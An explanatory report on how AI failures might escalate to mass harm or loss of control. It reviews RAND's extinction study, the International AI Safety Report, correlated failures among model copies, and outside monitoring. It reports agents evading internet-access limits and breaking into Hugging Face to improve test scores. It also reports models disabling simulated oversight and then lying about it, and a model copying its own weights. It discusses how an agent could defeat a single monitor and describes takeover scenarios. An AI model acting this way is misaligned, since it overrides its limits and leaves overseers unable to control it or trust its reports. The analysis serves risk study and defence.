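When the steps of an operation must happen in sequence, the operation takes at least as long as its slowest step. Suppose a physical attack requires 10 days of planning, 60 days to obtain equipment and 30 days to produce something harmful. An AI system that plans 100 times faster would shorten the attack from 100 days to about 90. An even faster system would save at most a few more hours.

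Purely digital disruption can spread in minutes to hours, because software can repeat a command on thousands of machines almost immediately. Physical damage usually takes longer because it needs equipment, materials or people. The times below are rough judgements.

| Route to mass harm | Step likely to take longest | Rough time for that step |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data at many organisations | Gaining access to enough of them | Days or longer, but none if the agent already has access |
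| Disrupting power, payments or hospitals through their software | Gaining access, then exhausting reserves such as cash and fuel | Hours to weeks |
| Making something physically dangerous | Obtaining equipment and materials, then producing it | Weeks to years |
| Taking over society's decisions by gradual delegation | Persuading institutions to hand them over | Years to decades |

Sometimes people have already completed the slowest step. In Google DeepMind's example of an agent that burns out a transmission line, engineers had built the line and connected it to software years earlier, so the agent only needed to send the wrong command. Nuclear weapons also already exist, so an agent would not have to build them. A comparison of routes to catastrophic harm should count only the steps that remain.

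### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed to be wiped out. The team then tried to disprove this, examining whether an AI could kill everyone but not whether it would try.

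- **Nuclear war:** Launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route.
- **Engineered disease:** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out.
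- **Deliberate heating of the climate:** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear what AI would contribute.

In any of these scenarios, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep running without people to maintain it. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) recounts that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

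Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An agent that mistakes one folder for another might cause a severe outage, but it would not then hunt down isolated survivors. Some steps would also be slow and visible. Producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would require a large industry, which workers, suppliers and governments would see.

The findings are much less reassuring about catastrophes short of extinction, which can happen without all four requirements being met. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, for example, AI produces false information that persuades leaders to launch a strike. The AI would not need to aim for extinction or survive the war. RAND also warns that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

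Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could order people to do physical work and spend as long as it liked on its plans. If so, the slowness of the steps RAND describes would offer little protection after a takeover. The objection is fair, but it assumes that people have lost control and could not regain it. The AI would first have to take control, and people could use any delay along the way to stop it.

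### How a local failure might become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, sets out a sequence that could connect an AI failure to a permanent catastrophe:

1. An AI system begins a hazardous course of action, or a person uses it for one.
2. The actions have serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to intervene effectively.
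5. A catastrophe affects civilisation as a whole.
6. People fail to preserve or recover what they need for a viable future.

Some steps might happen together, and gradual disempowerment could follow a different sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. The July break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for the first two steps but limited evidence for the third, since the agents spread through parts of one company and reached only a few other services. People intervened late but stopped the attack, and Hugging Face kept operating. The incident is therefore little evidence about whether society could recover from a larger failure.

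Failures of intervention and recovery may not be independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure may support both, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. An attack that cuts off communications could prevent engineers from stopping an agent and then from coordinating repairs. To use invented figures, if intervention fails in 10% of dangerous cases and recovery fails in 10% of those, 1% of dangerous cases end in permanent loss. If recovery failed in half of the cases in which intervention had failed, that share would rise to 5%.

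This is a further reason to keep fallback systems, such as a hospital's paper records, separate from the networks they would replace. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap", but give no scale for measuring it. Their analysis doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe and is mainly useful for finding the steps an argument has skipped.

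### Preparation may leave time to intervene

An attack that takes five minutes may require weeks of preparation. An agent might first have to find credentials, test its access or obtain computing power. If people can detect any of this, they could have weeks to intervene before the attack begins.

Suppose an agent prepares for 42 days and leaves its first trace on day 10, which gives people 32 days to stop it. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone notices a trace, the chance that someone notices in time is about 81%. But if only one in five people who notice a trace understands what it means, the daily chance of a warning falls to 1%, and the chance of a timely warning falls to about 28%. In this example, investigating each warning better could help as much as adding more alarms.

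OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. According to OpenAI, an agent first tried to get around the limits on its internet access on 8 May 2026, after receiving a task that required files from the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others for a missing file. About two months after that, on 11 July, agents obtained Hugging Face's internal data. The attempts in May were an early sign of the behaviour that led to this attack, although the agents were not planning it at the time. Staff who noticed some of this behaviour did not understand its significance.

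The weakness of this argument is that a more capable system might hide its preparations, a scenario Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Bengio and colleagues describe early signs of the abilities this would require. In laboratory experiments, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight systems and then made false statements about what they had done. Training that penalises such behaviour has reduced it, but can also lead models to evade the monitors.

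An AI agent would find it hard to conceal many separate actions, even if it could conceal each one reliably. If it had an independent 99% chance of concealing each of 100 actions, it would have only about a 37% chance of concealing them all. If a single monitor watched all 100 actions, the agent might greatly improve its odds by disabling that monitor. Independent monitors, run by different people and storing their records in different places, would make this harder.

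An agent might also skip preparation by using access it already has. If a company allows an agent to manage its power supply and backups, the agent can damage both without obtaining new credentials. The damage itself may then be the first detectable sign, so the company would have to rely on limits it had set earlier.

### When many copies fail together

Many agents run on copies of the same model, so they can share a weakness even if they never communicate. Thousands of human employees, by contrast, rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

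Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each run a service in a different town, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 towns have a failure each day, and the number seldom exceeds 20, so repair crews can plan for it. Now suppose all the failures have one cause, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring each day. When it occurs, all 10,000 towns lose the service at once. The average is still 10 failures a day, but the chance of a total failure within a year is about 31%.

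The second arrangement would look safer for most of that year, but it could prevent recovery, because towns that normally help one another would all need help at the same time. If the backup service used the same model, it might fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about essential institutions that share models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions.

Copies can also make one another more dangerous by cooperating. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Cooperation requires communication, so people may be able to interrupt it by isolating the copies from one another, but isolation would not remove a fault that the copies share.

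None of these agents seems to have acted as a safeguard against the others. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, quotes three agents that raised the question of whether to warn people, but reports that METR found no evidence that any of about 1,200 agents tried to. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been about one in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or something they shared, such as the lack of an obvious way to contact a person, held them all back.

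At least one of the copies refused to join the attack, but that did not stop the others. A company that wants some agents to watch others therefore needs to give the watching agents a way to raise an alarm, and to test whether they use it. Running different models in essential services may also reduce shared failures, if their training differs enough.

### The *International AI Safety Report* on loss of control

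In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that would make one possible. The report counts only a loss that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost, so a temporary escape from a sandbox does not qualify.

They identify three requirements: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The necessary abilities include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and surviving shutdown attempts. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a model) to new servers. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread by themselves, such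 as passing the identity checks for renting computers.

Some experts considered human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Numerical estimates do little to settle this disagreement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 10% to 99.99%. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who gave one of the lower figures, describing such estimates as "just making a wild guess".

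Events later in 2026 overtook several of the review's statements about cyberattacks.

| Statement in February 2026 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish | OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations with no person directing them | No |
| People still guided AI-assisted attacks and intervened when systems got stuck | The agents found their own ways around many obstacles | Not in these cases |
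| AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks with many steps | The July attack lasted for days, although most of its actions failed | Only partly |

Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. The closest case they knew of was from November 2025, when an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, though people still made the critical decisions. Their statement may have been accurate when they wrote it, but the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins had already happened and came to light only in August, so the lack of reports was weaker evidence than it seemed.

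The wider judgement about loss of control has held up better. OpenAI could end the runs its agents depended on, and the agents were trying to get a good score, not to escape human control permanently. In September, Axios still listed long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown among the abilities that AI would need to improve greatly.

But one reason for that judgement has weakened. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. A few months later, agents worked on an attack for days and adapted to many obstacles. The review also noted that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so its account of their limits is best read as a description of early 2026. Its conclusion about loss of control needs new tests, particularly of whether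 newer systems could keep operating after their developers tried to shut them down.

### Looking for runaway systems from outside

If preparation leaves traces, people outside the AI companies might be able to find them. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety about using public information to detect systems that have escaped human control. They identify 12 kinds of trace and recommend starting with three:

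- conversations that users have published, which may show an AI system deceiving people or disobeying them
- unexpected connections between computers, which may show a system spreading or using a model hosted elsewhere
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does

They consider two threats. In one, an agent escapes and acquires resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an organisation deliberately installed gradually exceeds its intended role. They would give priority to the second because it requires no new abilities. Investigators could look for it in public purchasing and budget records as well as in computer data, because the most important sign may be that staff have stopped checking the agent's decisions.

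Bollinger and colleagues rate inhuman speed as a weak sign because it is easy to imitate and ordinary programs also work quickly. They give more weight to a mismatch between methods and goals, such as an extremely sophisticated operation with a trivial purpose. The July break-in, in which hundreds of agents attacked a company to improve their scores on a test, would fit that description well.

Public monitoring would probably be too slow to stop a fast attack. If analysts needed five days to collect and assess evidence and two more to persuade a cloud company to act, their response would take a week. That might be soon enough to interrupt a month of preparation, but not to stop software that spread in three hours. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

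Much of the best evidence is also private. Many advanced agents send requests to models hosted by a small number of cloud companies, which can see traffic that outsiders cannot. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose an international monitoring network, independent of AI developers, with which the cloud companies would share data. The network would have much less data on an agent that ran entirely on its owner's machines. Its proposed methods also haven't faced a real test, since the paper appeared in June 2026, before the public knew of any of that year's break-ins.

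The OpenAI case shows how difficult such a test could be. According to OpenAI, agents in unrelated research created a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. The repository left a trace outside OpenAI's systems more than six weeks before the break-in, but an outside investigator who found it would still have had to work out that an AI agent had created it, who was running the agent and whether it mattered. Even with its private records, OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible for the break-in until nine days after they first obtained Hugging Face's internal data.
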